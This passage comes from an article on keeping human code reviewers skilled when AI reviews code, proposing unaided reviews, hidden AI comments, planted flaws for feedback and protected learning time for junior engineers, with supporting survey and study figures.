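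Training has not kept up with adoption. In Boughton and Reid's survey, 57% of respondents had no formal training in AI and only 19% highly trusted its recommendations. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), a software vendor's summary of an industry survey, reports that 79% of security operations centres use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Low stated trust may not protect people from automation bias. Participants in Yardim and colleagues' study were sceptical of AI's security advice but often pasted its code anyway.

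### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

Tufano and colleagues recommend that a person review the code before looking at the AI's comments. This should preserve the independent search that their participants gave up when they started from GPT-4's review. The researchers did not test this remedy, but of the four discussed here, it has the clearest connection to a measured problem.

Withholding the AI's comments until a person has reviewed the code delays feedback to the author. The team can avoid this delay by showing the comments to the author and hiding them from the reviewer. If the author then fixes the reported flaws before the review, security doesn't suffer, but the reviewer loses the chance to practice finding them.

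A team could reserve unaided human review for changes where a missed flaw would do the most harm, such as edits to permissions. The reviewer should record a verdict before seeing the AI's comments, because someone who has only skimmed the code can easily believe afterwards that they would have noticed the problem. The AI's findings can still block the merge while the comments are hidden.

### Regular unaided reviews

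Pilots and plant operators have long practised manual control so they can still take over from automation, and Bainbridge discussed having operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. Engineers could similarly review some code changes without AI. No study has tested whether this preserves a code reviewer's skill.

The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that unaided work is enough. In the three months after AI was introduced, its 19 doctors performed 648 examinations without AI, or about 34 each, yet their detection rate was lower than before. If AI caused the fall, regular unaided work did not prevent it. However, these examinations were ordinary work rather than designed practice, and nobody told the doctors what they had missed.

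If the team reveals the AI's comments after an unaided review, the engineer learns which flaws they overlooked, and the team learns which ones the AI overlooked. Microsoft's developers spent about six hours a week on review, so setting aside a tenth of that time for unaided reviews would take about 36 minutes a week. The team should choose the changes for these reviews at random, since engineers who choose for themselves may pick the easy ones.

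### Feedback on inserted flaws

Human reviewers see so few real vulnerabilities that a team may have to plant some and tell them which ones they missed, as airports do with fake images of weapons in baggage scans. The team can reuse the flawed changes it writes to test the AI, with the same block on merging them. It should include flaws that the AI is known to miss and hide the AI's comments on the others, because otherwise the exercise tests only whether people read those comments.

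The airports' experience makes it plausible that such feedback would help code reviewers, but is not evidence that it does. Screeners look at hundreds of images in a shift and learn the result within seconds, while a code reviewer might see two inserted flaws a month. Reviewers also need to know that the programme exists and that its purpose is training, or they may resent colleagues who plant errors in the code they review.

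Inserted flaws are a slow way to detect deskilling. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in people's catch rate from 50% to 40%, a team needs about 385 results from each of the periods it compares. Twenty engineers who each see two flaws a month would take almost ten months to produce that many. Noticing a fall from 50% to 25% would take only about 55 results per period, or six weeks. Either comparison needs a baseline, so a team should test its people before it introduces an AI reviewer, or at least soon after.

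### Protected work for juniors

Anthropic's trial is the best available argument for giving beginners some work without AI. The engineers who worked without it took only about two minutes longer. AI would probably save more time on familiar or repetitive tasks, and a manager under pressure will be tempted to let juniors delegate those. Kessel recommends that employers set aside time and budget for learning, and reports that nearly a third already allow professional development during working hours.

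The evidence does not justify banning juniors from using AI. A more moderate arrangement is to let them use it for explanations but not for answers. The junior reviews a change, states what could go wrong, and only then asks the AI or a senior colleague to criticise the review. AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI already offer learning modes that work roughly like this. Nobody has yet shown that juniors trained this way become better security reviewers. A company with enough new engineers could test this by randomly assigning half of them to the arrangement and giving everyone the same unaided review test a year later.
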